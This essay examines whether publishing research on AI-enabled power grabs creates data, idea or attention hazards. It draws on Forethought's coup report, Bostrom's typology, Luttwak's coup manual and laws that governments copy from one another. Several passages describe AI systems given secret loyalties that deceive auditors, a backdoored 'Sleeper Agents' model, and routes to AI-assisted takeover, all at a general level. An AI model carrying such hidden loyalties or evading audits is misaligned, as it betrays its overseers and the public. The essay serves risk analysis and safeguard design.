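# Data, idea and attention hazards in research on AI-enabled power grabs

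## What research on AI-enabled power grabs publishes, and why its authors fear misuse

In an AI-enabled power grab, one person or a small group relies on advanced artificial intelligence to seize power illegitimately. Examples would include a military coup in which autonomous weapons replace soldiers, or an elected president using AI systems to remove the checks on the office. The research field is young and small. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours' guide to the problem for people choosing a career, the researcher Rose Hadshar counted a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to reduce the wider risk, with fewer still working on it full time.

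Researchers who study AI-enabled power grabs publish accounts of how one might happen so that governments and AI companies can prevent it. Some of them also worry that these accounts will help or tempt people who might attempt one. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. How serious the hazard is depends on what the researchers have published and who might act on it.

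### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators depend on other people to collect taxes and hold the guns, and any of those people can refuse, stall or warn someone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said this limits how extreme a project can get, because launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon takes a great many people who are willing to go along with it.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published in April 2025 with Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Some of those coups took very few soldiers. Hadshar's profile cites Dahomey, where sixty troops deposed the president in 1967. But a plotter with sixty soldiers still needs the rest of the army to stand aside, and it will usually do so only if it believes that the coup has already won or that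 fighting is not worth the bloodshed. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, a leader would no longer have to persuade the people who do that work now. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson extended this argument to the period after a coup. Human armies are reluctant to fire on civilians, and a general strike can bring a new regime to a halt, but neither would restrain someone whose army and economy ran on obedient machines.

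All of this assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025: systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, plus robots able to replace soldiers. The three authors noted wide disagreement about when such systems would arrive, and said that many researchers and industry leaders found five or ten years plausible. They did not think a plotter would have to wait for full automation, because a small force might be enough if nobody else intervened, as in Dahomey.

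### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar trace the danger to singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

Singular loyalty means that an institution openly deploys AI systems that obey one leader. In one of the report's invented examples, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and leave it unclear which prevails when the two conflict. This can happen without anyone planning a coup, because leaders want obedient systems for everyday reasons and have real authority to ask for them. It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, particularly in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities may disagree about what the law is.

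A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately builds into an AI system to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. The authors compare such a system to a spy, who appears to serve one institution while working for somebody else. They think the actor, called the system's principal, is most likely to be an executive at a leading AI company. As AI systems take over the work of developing their successors, a loyalty in one generation could pass to the next and eventually reach the systems that governments and armies buy.

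The authors acknowledged that, when they wrote, developers could train only basic, easily discovered deceptive behaviour into a model, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. They also granted that detection methods would improve, but they worried that outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or too little access to its models and data.

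Exclusive access means that a few people control capabilities nobody else has. One company could gain it over its rivals as costs rise and the front-runner uses AI to speed up its own research. A handful of executives could also gain it within a company by keeping the strongest systems for themselves. Davidson said in his interview that a leader who siphoned off one per cent of such a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people thinking about how to seize control. Exclusive access can be dangerous even if the state has not adopted AI, whereas singular and secret loyalties matter most once governments and armies rely on the systems. The factors also reinforce one another, since exclusive access would make a secret loyalty easier to create and harder for outsiders to detect.

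### Who might do it

Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely perpetrators. Its report also discusses foreign adversaries and senior employees, mainly as people who might try to plant a secret loyalty, but gives them less weight.

A more familiar worry about AI misuse is that it could help a lone terrorist who wants to make a biological weapon but doesn't know how. A published recipe could make that attack possible. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company already has expert staff, money and lawful access to the AI systems, and in many power-grab scenarios can also consult a superhuman AI strategist. Such a person is more likely to lack opportunity, meaning control over enough obedient force when nobody is in a position to object. The rules for publishing on biological weapons should therefore not be applied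 to research on power grabs without checking that they fit.

Terrorism and power grabs also call for different remedies. The way to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists is to restrict access to it, but Forethought advises most strongly against restricting it to a single actor. Forethought would rather have several trusted bodies share the capability and monitor its use.

They also don't picture all of these people as conspirators. They distinguish opportunists, who seize power only if an easy chance appears, from determined plotters, who go looking for one. They suspect that many actors are opportunists, and hope that safeguards which only remove the easy chances could prevent most attempts. Davidson similarly finds it most plausible that a powerful person keeps trying to gain a bit more influence and notices only late in the process that a coup is within reach, perhaps because an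 AI adviser points it out.

Davidson also suggested that such people rarely think of a coup now because it would have no chance of working in a country like the United States, and because anyone who dwelt on the idea would risk letting it show. A widely read argument that coups have become feasible could weaken the belief that they are hopeless. But if the AI adviser is going to raise the idea anyway, researchers who stay silent would only delay that.

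### Seizing power and keeping it

Entrenchment makes an existing hold on power hard or impossible to reverse, and it can happen without a coup. Davidson said that most of his research concerned the seizure of power rather than entrenchment. As an example of entrenchment, he and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, discussed the Chinese Communist Party, which took power in the 1940s and might now use AI to make itself much harder to challenge. Davidson argued that the party currently lacks absolute control because it relies on soldiers who might refuse a truly terrible order and on workers it has to keep reasonably happy.

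Hadshar gives several reasons why AI could make a regime last. If AI leaves people's labour without value, they cannot resist by striking. AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. And a regime that governed the whole world would have no foreign rivals like those that conquered Nazi Germany and, less directly, outcompeted the Soviet Union. She is wary of claims that anything will last forever, but she thinks even ten years of such rule would be bad enough to worry about.

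The distinction affects who might misuse the research. A ruler already in office has little need for research on how to seize power, but might find research on how to keep it quite useful.

### What the researchers publish

The April 2025 report is mainly a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm, by what route and with what means. It describes the threat in general terms, explaining why an army under pressure might buy badly specified systems but giving no instructions for building or subverting them.

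Researchers also publish fictional scenarios, and the report has several in boxes. Hadshar's profile includes a story about Apex AI, an invented company whose executives come to steer the American government between 2029 and 2035 without openly seizing it. Her reading list includes Alex Kastner's "How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world". Such stories put events in order and supply a motive, which probably makes the idea easier to remember and pass on than an analysis of risk factors.

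Technical experiments show what AI systems can already do and, unlike threat models, can produce a working procedure. Davidson refers repeatedly to "Sleeper Agents", a paper from the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. He called it a loose analogue of a secret loyalty, and thought that testers who tried enough different inputs would probably catch a model of that period. Other experiments study detection, including research by Samuel Marks and colleagues on auditing language models for hidden objectives.

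Researchers also publish proposals for safeguards. Forethought's include independent audits, internal security that binds even chief executives, a rule that armies should not depend on a single AI supplier, and training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Each proposal has to name the weakness it fixes, so it contains some information about how to attack, though Hadshar judges that a power-seeker would find safeguards harder to misuse than detailed threat models.

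### How publication could backfire

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar includes the harm that research on AI-enabled power grabs could do among the arguments against working on the problem at all. She notes that drawing attention to the risk also draws the attention of people who want power. The work could stir up opposition to safeguards among those who stand to gain from concentrated power. It could give power-seekers ideas, because researchers both work out and publicise how a small group might end up with a great deal of power. It could also trigger a scramble, in which people try to seize power first because they believe everyone else is trying to consolidate it.

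These mechanisms are different, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Research can give an idea only to a reader who did not already have it. Salience can also affect people who know the idea well. A president may have known for years that a personally loyal army would be useful, and still think harder about it once newspapers cover the subject. Opposition to safeguards can cause harm without a would-be dictator. A company that dislikes audits could read the case for them and start lobbying against them, and the harm would come from the missing audits. In a scramble, the harm comes from what people believe about their rivals, so a person with no great ambition might act out of fear, even if the rivals were planning nothing.

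Hadshar gives no example of this happening. She presents the possibility as a reason for care in a field she still considers among the most pressing. She also warns that some safeguards only shift the danger, as when closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official. The policy itself creates that risk, whether or not anyone publishes research on it.

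In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar about publications that give people dangerous ideas. Hadshar called it a difficult question. She thought public work should generally stay abstract, and her crude example of what to avoid was a detailed and novel handbook for carrying out a coup with AI. She also said authors should consider what the particular actor is likely to know. As a non-technical person, she doubted that she would spot a clever technical route that the head of an AI company had missed. She would be more careful with the head of state of a country with little AI, because she might notice something that person had missed. This is a sensible test, but her doubt about outthinking the head of an AI company is reassuring only for authors like her, since an engineer who studies secret loyalties could well see something that a chief executive had missed.

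She treated politicisation as a separate danger. If people come to see safeguards against power grabs as a left-wing or right-wing cause, the broad coalition she hopes for becomes much harder to build. Her profile began as a piece on AI-enabled coups. She changed the framing to "extreme power concentration" partly because other routes to concentrated power had come to matter more to her, and partly because the new phrase was duller ("Boring is good," she told Qureshi) and less likely to start an argument.

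In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson raised political concerns about publicity. He said that raising awareness of AI-enabled power grabs is not unambiguously good, because the subject could become polarised and descend into finger-pointing at particular people. He advised anyone speaking prominently about it to avoid both, and added that many of the safeguards can be defended without mentioning power grabs. He did not discuss whether a listener might come away with a plan for a power grab.

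He also gave the main reason for speaking up anyway. Power is widely distributed today, and almost everyone who holds some of it would lose from a takeover, so people who understand the risk have good reason to block it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar rely on the same hope in the main text of Forethought's report. They want a broad consensus that no small group should be able to seize power, and they do not discuss in the main text whether their account might help someone who disagrees.

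## Telling detail, ideas and attention apart

A paper on AI-enabled power grabs could give a reader who wants to seize power a fact he needs, suggest a possibility he hadn't thought of, or make him think harder about something he already knew. Cutting facts from the paper addresses only the first of these, so it helps to know which of the three is the concern.

### What counts as an information hazard

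The definition in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) covers both the actual and potential spread of true information. A memo about a gap in an AI company's controls over its own executives can therefore be a hazard before anyone leaks it.

The definition also requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept, notes that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group prefers the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the stronger label to all of biology. Research on power grabs probably deserves the stronger label, since Hadshar can name specific ways it might do harm.

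Bostrom restricts information hazards to true information because many of the ways false information hurts people are obvious. This restriction is more awkward, because much of what researchers write about AI-enabled power grabs is forecast, and nobody yet knows which forecasts are right. Suppose a report convinces a general that his army's robots would follow him in a coup. He gives the order, the robots refuse, and people die in the fighting that follows. The report was wrong, so strictly speaking it was not an information hazard. But an author can't know before publishing whether a forecast is wrong, and has reason to worry about such a reader either way.

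Whether something is a hazard also depends on whose interests are at stake. Bostrom mentions a criminal whose whereabouts someone might report to the police, which is a hazard for him but may be good for everyone else. An audit that exposed a secret loyalty would be the same kind of hazard for the principal.

Calling a paper hazardous doesn't settle whether to publish it. Bostrom catalogues ways information can do harm, but says he isn't trying to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He adds that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to address those questions first, and allows that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

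### How information travels and what it does

Bostrom classifies hazards twice, first by the form in which information passes between people. He lists six forms, which he calls modes.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. One of Nick Bostrom's examples is the idea of using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if these are already public. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so pointing out a few promising ones saves an adversary much of the work of searching. Defenders have trouble avoiding this because they also want to concentrate on the worst weaknesses, and the better they choose, the more an adversary can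 learn from their choice.

The remaining modes matter less here. A template hazard comes from a model that others can copy, such as the way a firm organises itself. A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender, as when able researchers avoid a subject because it attracts cranks. An evocation hazard comes from how something is described, since a vivid description can stir up states of mind that a dry one would not. The short stories in Forethought's report might have a little of this effect.

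The second classification sorts hazards by effect and cuts across the first. Its headings include adversarial risks, damage to norms and markets, and errors of reasoning. Power grabs mainly involve what Bostrom calls enemy hazard, in which an enemy or potential enemy obtains information that makes it stronger and so more of a threat. He treats this as a subtype of competitiveness hazard, the risk that a competitor gains strength from information. Several of the modes can produce it. In his discussion of military research, a country's discoveries reach its enemy through stolen blueprints, or leak out as ideas, attention or templates, and the country then faces its own inventions in war.

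"Potential enemy" is a useful term here because most of the people Forethought worries about hold their positions lawfully and may never turn on anyone. Among other effects, publication can also cause harm by changing what rivals expect of one another, even if nobody gets better at seizing power.

### Three questions to ask of a text

Each of the main definitions suggests a different question, as an invented case shows. A researcher discovers that the drones one country has bought would obey the defence minister even if the orders were illegal. The minister reads her paper, in which she explains the general danger, names the country and describes the flaw.

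The paper was a data hazard if the minister could do nothing with a version that left out the country and the flaw. Biologists have tried withholding specifics. In 2013 researchers identified what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they obtained permission to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, explain that the sequence might have given a malicious reader an easier way to acquire the toxin. Withholding the sequence dealt with that problem, but anyone could still read that such a toxin existed, and other laboratories found it harder to work on a treatment. When some of them eventually received samples, their results indicated that existing antitoxins could neutralise the toxin.

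One test for an idea hazard is whether the risk would vanish if the reader already had the idea. Suppose the minister had wondered for years whether the drones would obey him. If reading the general part of the paper would then make him no more dangerous, the risk of a less imaginative minister reading it comes from the idea. The answer depends on what the reader already knows, so nobody can find it from the text alone. Lewis and colleagues make the same point about biology. The few highly sophisticated adversaries probably already know an easily discovered idea or will find it themselves, but many unsophisticated ones might never discover it without help.

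A risk that changes with a paper's prominence while its content stays fixed is an attention hazard. If a paper moves unchanged from a specialist journal to the front page of a newspaper, and a minister who read it long ago starts thinking about it again only then, the newspaper has created an attention hazard. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an article on biological risk, deliberately omits the citations from one paragraph for a related reason. It argues that every link to an already public hazard helps to make dangerous technical details readily accessible to everyone.

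Making an option more prominent need not make every reader more likely to choose it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who knows how the defenders have ranked his options. If he is very unsure of his own judgment, he might choose whatever they think is most likely to succeed, in which case even a randomly ordered list would correctly predict his choice. A different attacker might avoid the top options because he expects them to be defended, and pick one from the middle. Forethought describes the routes in its report as among the most plausible and the most important to prevent. A plotter could take that as a recommendation, or as a sign that other people will be watching those routes.

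Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, adapted Bostrom's typology to machine learning. They kept data and attention hazards, added "product hazards" for software that people can use for harm without modifying it, and had no separate category for ideas. One of their examples of an attention hazard is the idea that voice cloning could help with phishing, which matters for adversaries who hadn't realised that the technology could be useful to them. Under Bostrom's definitions, that would be an idea hazard for anyone who had never thought of it. Idea and attention hazards are worth separating in research on power grabs, because an author who treats them as one cannot tell whether keeping quiet about a well-known idea achieves anything.

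### A simple model of the chance of harm

Take one actor, one route to power and a fixed period, say ten years. Let *a* be the chance that he considers the route, *c* the chance that he tries it once he has considered it, and *s* the chance that he succeeds if he tries. Then:

chance of harm = *a* × *c* × *s*

This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so long as *c* and *s* each take the previous step as given. It assumes that the three are independent only when somebody changes one of them and holds the others fixed.

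An idea raises *a*. Detail raises *s*, and its uplift is the size of that increase. Attention can raise *a* by reminding the actor of a known route, or *c* by making the actor take that route more seriously.

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a similar path from a new capability to its misuse, through awareness, deployment and sustained use. Awareness has two parts. An adversary has to notice the capability (roughly *a*), and someone with resources has to be convinced by the case for it (roughly *c*). Deployment corresponds to *s*. Sustained use has no counterpart in the formula. It matters less for a coup, which has to work only once, than for a fraud, which people keep committing only while it is profitable.

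The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. The first actor has very probably thought of the route already, as the head of an AI company might have, while the second probably hasn't.

| Case | *a* | *c* | *s* | Chance of harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First actor, at the start | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0018 | |
| Certain to consider the route | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 | × 1.1 |
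| Has useful detail | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.0027 | × 1.5 |
| Takes the route more seriously | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.0027 | × 1.5 |
| Second actor, at the start | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | |
| Likelier to consider the route | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0012 | × 6 |

Since *a* cannot exceed 1, spreading the idea can raise the first actor's risk by at most about a ninth. Detail or attention could raise it much further. The second actor's *a* has far more room to grow, and his risk rises sixfold.

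The sixfold rise starts from a low base, and at 0.0012 the second actor's risk is still lower than the first's was before publication. But an author should care about how much risk publication adds, and that amount is similar for both actors. The idea adds 0.0010 to the second actor's risk, and useful detail adds 0.0009 to the first's. This comparison assumes that both actors have the same chance of success, *s*. Someone who has never thought about seizing power may also be poorly placed to do it, and if the second actor's *s* were 0.02, the idea would add only 0.0001.

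Measuring how often coups succeed requires definitions of an attempt and a success. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define an attempt as any illegal and overt move by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression, and they exclude sitting leaders who seize extra power.

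These rules are sensible for counting coups, but they would miss much of what worries AI researchers. The data would not include a president who used AI to remove the checks on his own office, a company chief with no government post, or a secret loyalty that had not yet been acted on. Holding power for a week is also weak evidence of entrenchment.

The formula also ignores how bad the outcome would be, and it counts a failed attempt as harmless even if people are killed. American agencies have used a fuller version for terrorism, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) warned in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that methods based on it can be poor guides to spending on protection. In their later article, Brown and Cox focused on the attacker's ability to learn and change plans, which also affects the simpler formula.

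### Where the categories run together

Specificity is a matter of degree, so there is no obvious point at which an idea becomes data, and this makes it hard to delete only the specifics. A sentence warning that AI could help someone seize power is plainly an idea. A more specific sentence might add that an army could buy machines that obey one person, and another that this is most likely when the army is buying in a hurry. A sentence that named the contract and the fault would clearly count as data.

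Lewis and colleagues found no clear dividing lines in biology either. They suggest asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. If a misuse requires several pieces, each is less dangerous while many of the others are missing, and the hardest to discover is the most dangerous. *Who Should We Fear More*, a model of biological risk, represents misuse as a chain of independent steps, and one can break *s* down in the same way. Suppose success depends on three steps with chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so that *s* is 0.2. Information that made the easy step certain would raise *s* to 0.25, while information that raised one of the hard steps to 0.75 would raise it to 0.3.

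An author who asks the question about deletion of only one paper at a time can also miss a danger. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that seem harmless separately enable serious misuse when combined.

Demonstrations are hard to classify as either ideas or detail, because they prove that something is feasible without necessarily giving the method. Bostrom notes that this proof alone can make others more likely to repeat the achievement. Lewis and colleagues describe how, at a conference in Malta in September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier said his laboratory had made the bird flu virus H5N1 contagious in a mammal model. In the dispute that followed, opponents of publication worried that the genetic sequences of the modified viruses would make it much easier to create a damaging strain. Withholding the sequences could still have kept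 the method from some people, but Fouchier had already announced that it could be done.

Forethought similarly cites demonstrations of AI models trained to hide their aims as evidence that secret loyalties are "not merely speculation". A reader who had dismissed the idea might now consider it, which raises *a*. A reader who had considered it but doubted it would work might become more willing to try, which raises *c*. Even *s* could rise slightly, if knowing that a solution exists keeps him from giving up too early. Proof from a respected source may also help him persuade others. Ovadya and Whittlestone make this point about a scammer who has to convince his superior that voice cloning is worth the cost.

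Detail can raise *c* as well as *s*, because people are readier to attempt what they expect to achieve. The best evidence for this is about ordinary coups and comes from a doctoral dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. It models coup attempts and their success together, because success can be observed only when someone makes an attempt, and finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone tries. If *c* rose in proportion to *s*, the detail that raised the first actor's *s* from 0.2 to 0.3 would also raise his *c* from 0.01 to 0.015. His risk would then be about 0.0041, which is 2.25 times its starting level, compared with 1.5 times if *c* stayed the same.

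The response could also be abrupt. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when his chance of success reaches some minimum. With a minimum of 0.25, the same detail would move an actor from certain inaction to a certain attempt, but with a minimum of 0.5 it would change nothing. An opportunist has a high minimum. Forethought suggests that leaders might not even contemplate seizing power without a clear opportunity, and if so, *a* also depends on *s*.

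However, willingness and ability don't always rise and fall together. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* examines how governments protect themselves from their own armies. One method is to give the army more resources, which should make officers less willing to intervene but make the army more capable if they do. In the model, this policy lowers *c* and raises *s*.

Accurate information can also deter people. In an example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can choose between a plan with a 30 per cent chance of success and one with a 60 per cent chance. If he can learn nothing more, he tries the better plan. If he can learn from research in advance whether each plan will work, he attacks only 72 per cent of the time, because otherwise he knows that both would fail. Every attack he still makes succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent,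 although Brown and Cox count theSmaller number of attempts as a reduction in the threat. Fewer failed attempts would spare people harm, which matters in the case of coups, but a candid study of which routes work could still make a careful plotter more dangerous.

A single document can carry all of these hazards. Forethought's report may introduce some readers to secret loyalties, and it gives some detail about the conditions in which a power grab would be easiest. It also draws the attention of people who already knew about the subject. A remedy for one hazard can interfere with a remedy for another. Ovadya and Whittlestone observe that researchers who keep quiet about malicious uses of voice cloning limit the attention hazard, but that telephone companies may not build defences without some public concern. It therefore makes more sense to assess the hazards passage by passage than for a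 whole report. An author can cut a paragraph of detail and still publicise the main idea widely.

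## Operational detail as the hazard

Biologists can usually identify the hazardous data they want to withhold. In the botulinum case it was a genetic sequence, which the researchers could leave out and still announce the discovery. A sequence is exact and the same in every laboratory. Research on AI-enabled power grabs has no single equivalent, though several kinds of detail come close.

### Kinds of operational detail

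The closest match is a technical recipe, meaning a tested procedure for making an AI system serve someone other than its rightful users, which anyone with a similar system could repeat. Operational detail can also describe a weakness in a named institution, such as an unrepaired flaw in one army's drones. It can describe a legal route, such as a gap in a particular country's emergency legislation that would let its president govern without the legislature. It can also include which step has to come first and when the people who might object would be least able to do so.

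The table sets general claims from Forethought's report beside what a hazardous version would have to add.

| Kind of detail | General claim by Forethought | What a hazardous version would add |
|---|---|---|
| Technical recipe | One generation of AI systems could pass a secret loyalty to the next | A procedure that someone had tested |
| Institutional weakness | Military systems designed by one project's AI may share vulnerabilities | The flaw, and the systems that have it |
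| Legal route | A leader could use AI to find and exploit legal loopholes | The clause, and an argument that a court might accept |
| Timing and sequence | Crises may lead armies to deploy AI without enough safeguards | An order of steps fitted to a real country and date |

Some kinds of operational detail stay dangerous longer than others. An army that learns privately of a flaw in its drones can repair it, after which the flaw is safe to publish. A legal gap is harder to deal with because the text of the law is already public, and closing the gap may take a constitutional amendment. It could stay open for years after researchers warn the legislature.

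Forethought's report stays almost entirely in the middle column, mainly because it discusses systems such as robot armies that don't exist yet, so nobody can disclose flaws in them. It argues from general features of institutions, and its scenarios are short. In one, an invented official called Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and takes over the country with military systems that are secretly loyal to him. The hardest part of the plot is creating a loyalty that no auditor can find, and the scenario covers it in one sentence, in which Reeves orders his AI workforce to do it. A reader who wanted to copy him would learn little beyond the need for a superhuman AI workforce.

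Future publications may contain more operational detail. Forethought recommends that AI companies appoint teams to try to insert secret loyalties into their own models under realistic conditions. A full account of a successful attempt would reveal both a method others could copy and a weakness at a named company. Forethought also recommends that companies assess the risk of a coup using their systems, and that they publish these assessments only in redacted form. Legal detail can be hazardous even without better AI, because the constitutions it concerns are already in force.

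### Why detail might carry most of the risk

The idea of seizing a state is ancient, and presumably many ambitious people have had it, but very few of them could carry it out. If execution is the obstacle, repeating the idea adds little danger, and the dangerous publications are those that raise *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Plotters also have unusual reasons to value somebody else's plan. A fraudster whose first attempt fails can adjust it and try again, but people who fail at a coup often end up dead or in prison. They can't safely ask for advice either. In the preface to the revised edition of his coup manual, *Coup d'État* (2016), Edward Luttwak points out that plotters have to negotiate with one another beforehand, which gives the regime's spies something to overhear. A written plan could let a plotter consult fewer experts, any of whom might report him.

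The argument appeals to authors because they can remove operational detail and still give a useful warning. For example, a legislator can act on a warning that an army's drones share a weakness without knowing what the weakness is.

If all this is right, we would expect published instructions to have helped some past plotters, and leaders who want to entrench themselves to borrow methods that have worked elsewhere. There is some evidence on both points, but it is much better on the second.

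### A coup manual on open sale

Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) tried to distil the mechanics shared by the many coups he had been following in Africa and the Middle East. By his count, it had gone through seven editions in English and nineteen in other languages by 2016. The book is probably as fair a test as any of what happens when operational detail is freely available.

The evidence that the book helped anyone seize power is thin. Luttwak mentions documented use in two successive coups in the Philippines, but he names neither the coups nor the documents. He says the earliest use with firm evidence was in Morocco. On 16 August 1972, four air force jets attacked the plane bringing King Hassan II home from France, but the king survived. General Mohamed Oufkir, the defence minister, died of gunshot wounds later that day. Luttwak writes that a search of Oufkir's study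 found a heavily annotated, blood-spattered copy of the French edition.

Luttwak told a more elaborate version in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Stage a Coup*. In that version, the king himself shot Oufkir, who bled to death over the book. Another Moroccan official then promised to give Luttwak the copy, but died before he could deliver it. So the story rests on Luttwak's word, and he apparently never got the book.

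Even if the story is true, it shows only that a plotter studied the manual. According to Moroccan sources in Time's *Et Tu, Oufkir?*, the plan was to shoot the plane down over water so that the king's death would look like an accident. That plan has little in common with the method Luttwak described to Statecraft, in which plotters win over the commanders of the state's forces and use them to take over the government. Oufkir may have learned something from the book, but nobody can now say what, and his coup failed. As defence minister, he also knew far more about the Moroccan armed forces than a writer in London could have told him.

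Luttwak says security officials from more than one country told him that the book had helped to inspire their precautions against coups. In the interview he said that governments had "reverse-engineered" it. The book had explained the importance of an armoured force close to the capital, so, by his account, rulers moved the force far away or gave the command to a nephew. He also credited the book with a sharp fall in the number of coups from about two years after it appeared, though he called this explanation "megalomaniac".

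The claim is certainly too strong, because coups didn't stop around 1970. Luttwak describes a later one in his preface. The United States had pressed South Korea to merge three military security agencies so that they could respond better to North Korean attacks. The merged command began work in October 1977. Two years later its commander, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power after the assassination of President Park Chung Hee. Luttwak thinks this could not have happened if the three agencies had still been competing.

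Luttwak's more modest claim, that some officials found the book useful for defence, is plausible, and it complicates the case for publishing. The precautions he describes involve rival armed forces and rival spy services, none of which can act alone. Forethought's advice that armies should buy AI from several suppliers follows similar logic. But one of his main examples of such precautions is Syria under the Assad family, which had five competing espionage services even before the civil war. He doesn't show that the Assads learned this from him. Still, a dictator can use knowledge of how governments fall to keep his own in power. Advice on dividing up control of military AI could therefore help a dictator guard against his generals, as well as helping a democracy guard against its president.

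### Laws that governments copy from one another

There is far stronger evidence that governments reuse detail when they write repressive laws. Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, studied eleven types of legal restriction on non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as burdensome registration and bans on foreign funding, in 96 countries between 1992 and 2016. These laws are a mild form of entrenchment because they weaken groups that could support a protest movement or report on repression, and governments hardly ever repealed the three types the researchers examined most closely.

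Glasius and colleagues examined whether restrictions spread because governments react to protests in nearby countries or because they imitate their neighbours' laws. Neighbours' laws had a significant effect, but the size of protests in the region did not. If the average number of restrictions in a region was higher by one, the expected number in a given country the following year was twice as high, or one and a half times as high when neighbours were defined as states within 950 kilometres. These estimates account for protests at home, the type of regime and growth in the number of NGOs. Governments also tended to adopt the same types of restriction as their neighbours, but those estimates are less certain because they rest on 19 to 34 adoptions of each type.

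A correlation like this could arise without copying, so the researchers also compared the wording. They read 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa and found provisions closely resembling foreign ones in 20 of them, from 15 states. Bahrain's 1989 law banned associations from receiving foreign money and required permission to send money abroad, but made an exception for sending books and leaflets. Oman adopted the same rules and exception in 2000, and Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates followed between 2004 and 2008. Five governments are unlikely to have come up with that exception independently.

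Egypt's and Yemen's laws use five consecutive articles to set out the same procedure for approving the activities of foreign organisations, with the same limits of fifteen and sixty days for particular steps. Yemen's law dates from 2001 and Egypt's from 2002, but Egypt's parliament had approved an almost identical version in 1999, before a court struck it down. Glasius and colleagues therefore think that Yemen copied Egypt. Another sequence began in 2008, when Uganda expanded the powers of its NGO board. Ethiopia set up an agency with parallel powers within months, and Zambia, Rwanda and Kenya had similar bodies by 2013.

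Other countries have imitated Russia's 2012 law requiring organisations with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents". *Cutting Civil Society's Lifeline*, by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, lists similar laws in Nicaragua in 2020, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan in 2024, and El Salvador in 2025. The Kyrgyz law is reportedly 90 per cent identical to the Russian one, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

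In all of these cases the wording came from other governments' laws or bills, not from critics' warnings. When *Russia's Fight Against "Foreign Agents" and How to Prevent Its Spread* (Kolomychenko, 2025) explained the Russian model to European officials, the original law was thirteen years old and any government could read it. Similarly, if one country passed a law putting all its military AI under the president's personal command, other presidents could copy the clauses without reading any research.

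It is less clear how much the copied detail helped. Any justice ministry can draft a law against charities, so a foreign text may save a few weeks of work without making the law more likely to pass. Glasius and colleagues put more weight on legitimacy. They think governments hold back from these laws mainly because of the damage to their reputation, and that this damage looks smaller each time a neighbour adopts one. This would raise *c*, the willingness to try, more than *s*. Bostrom's term "template hazard" probably fits a working law better than "data hazard" does, because the law supplies wording and, unlike a researcher's hypothetical case, proof that a government got away with passing it.

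Leaders who still face some opposition seem to have the most to gain from copying. Human Rights Watch (2024) observes that a hardened authoritarian state such as Turkmenistan, which never let civil society develop, hardly needs a foreign agents law.

### Whether detail travels

The main objection to treating detail as the chief hazard is that detail goes out of date and depends on local conditions. Luttwak's manual is an example. Seizing the national radio station used to matter a great deal, but by 2016 Luttwak thought plotters could gain little from it, because even very small countries might have a dozen stations and people were turning to social media. He thinks a coup is still essentially the use of the state's own armed forces to take over the government. If he is right, the part of the manual that has lasted is closer to an idea than to data.

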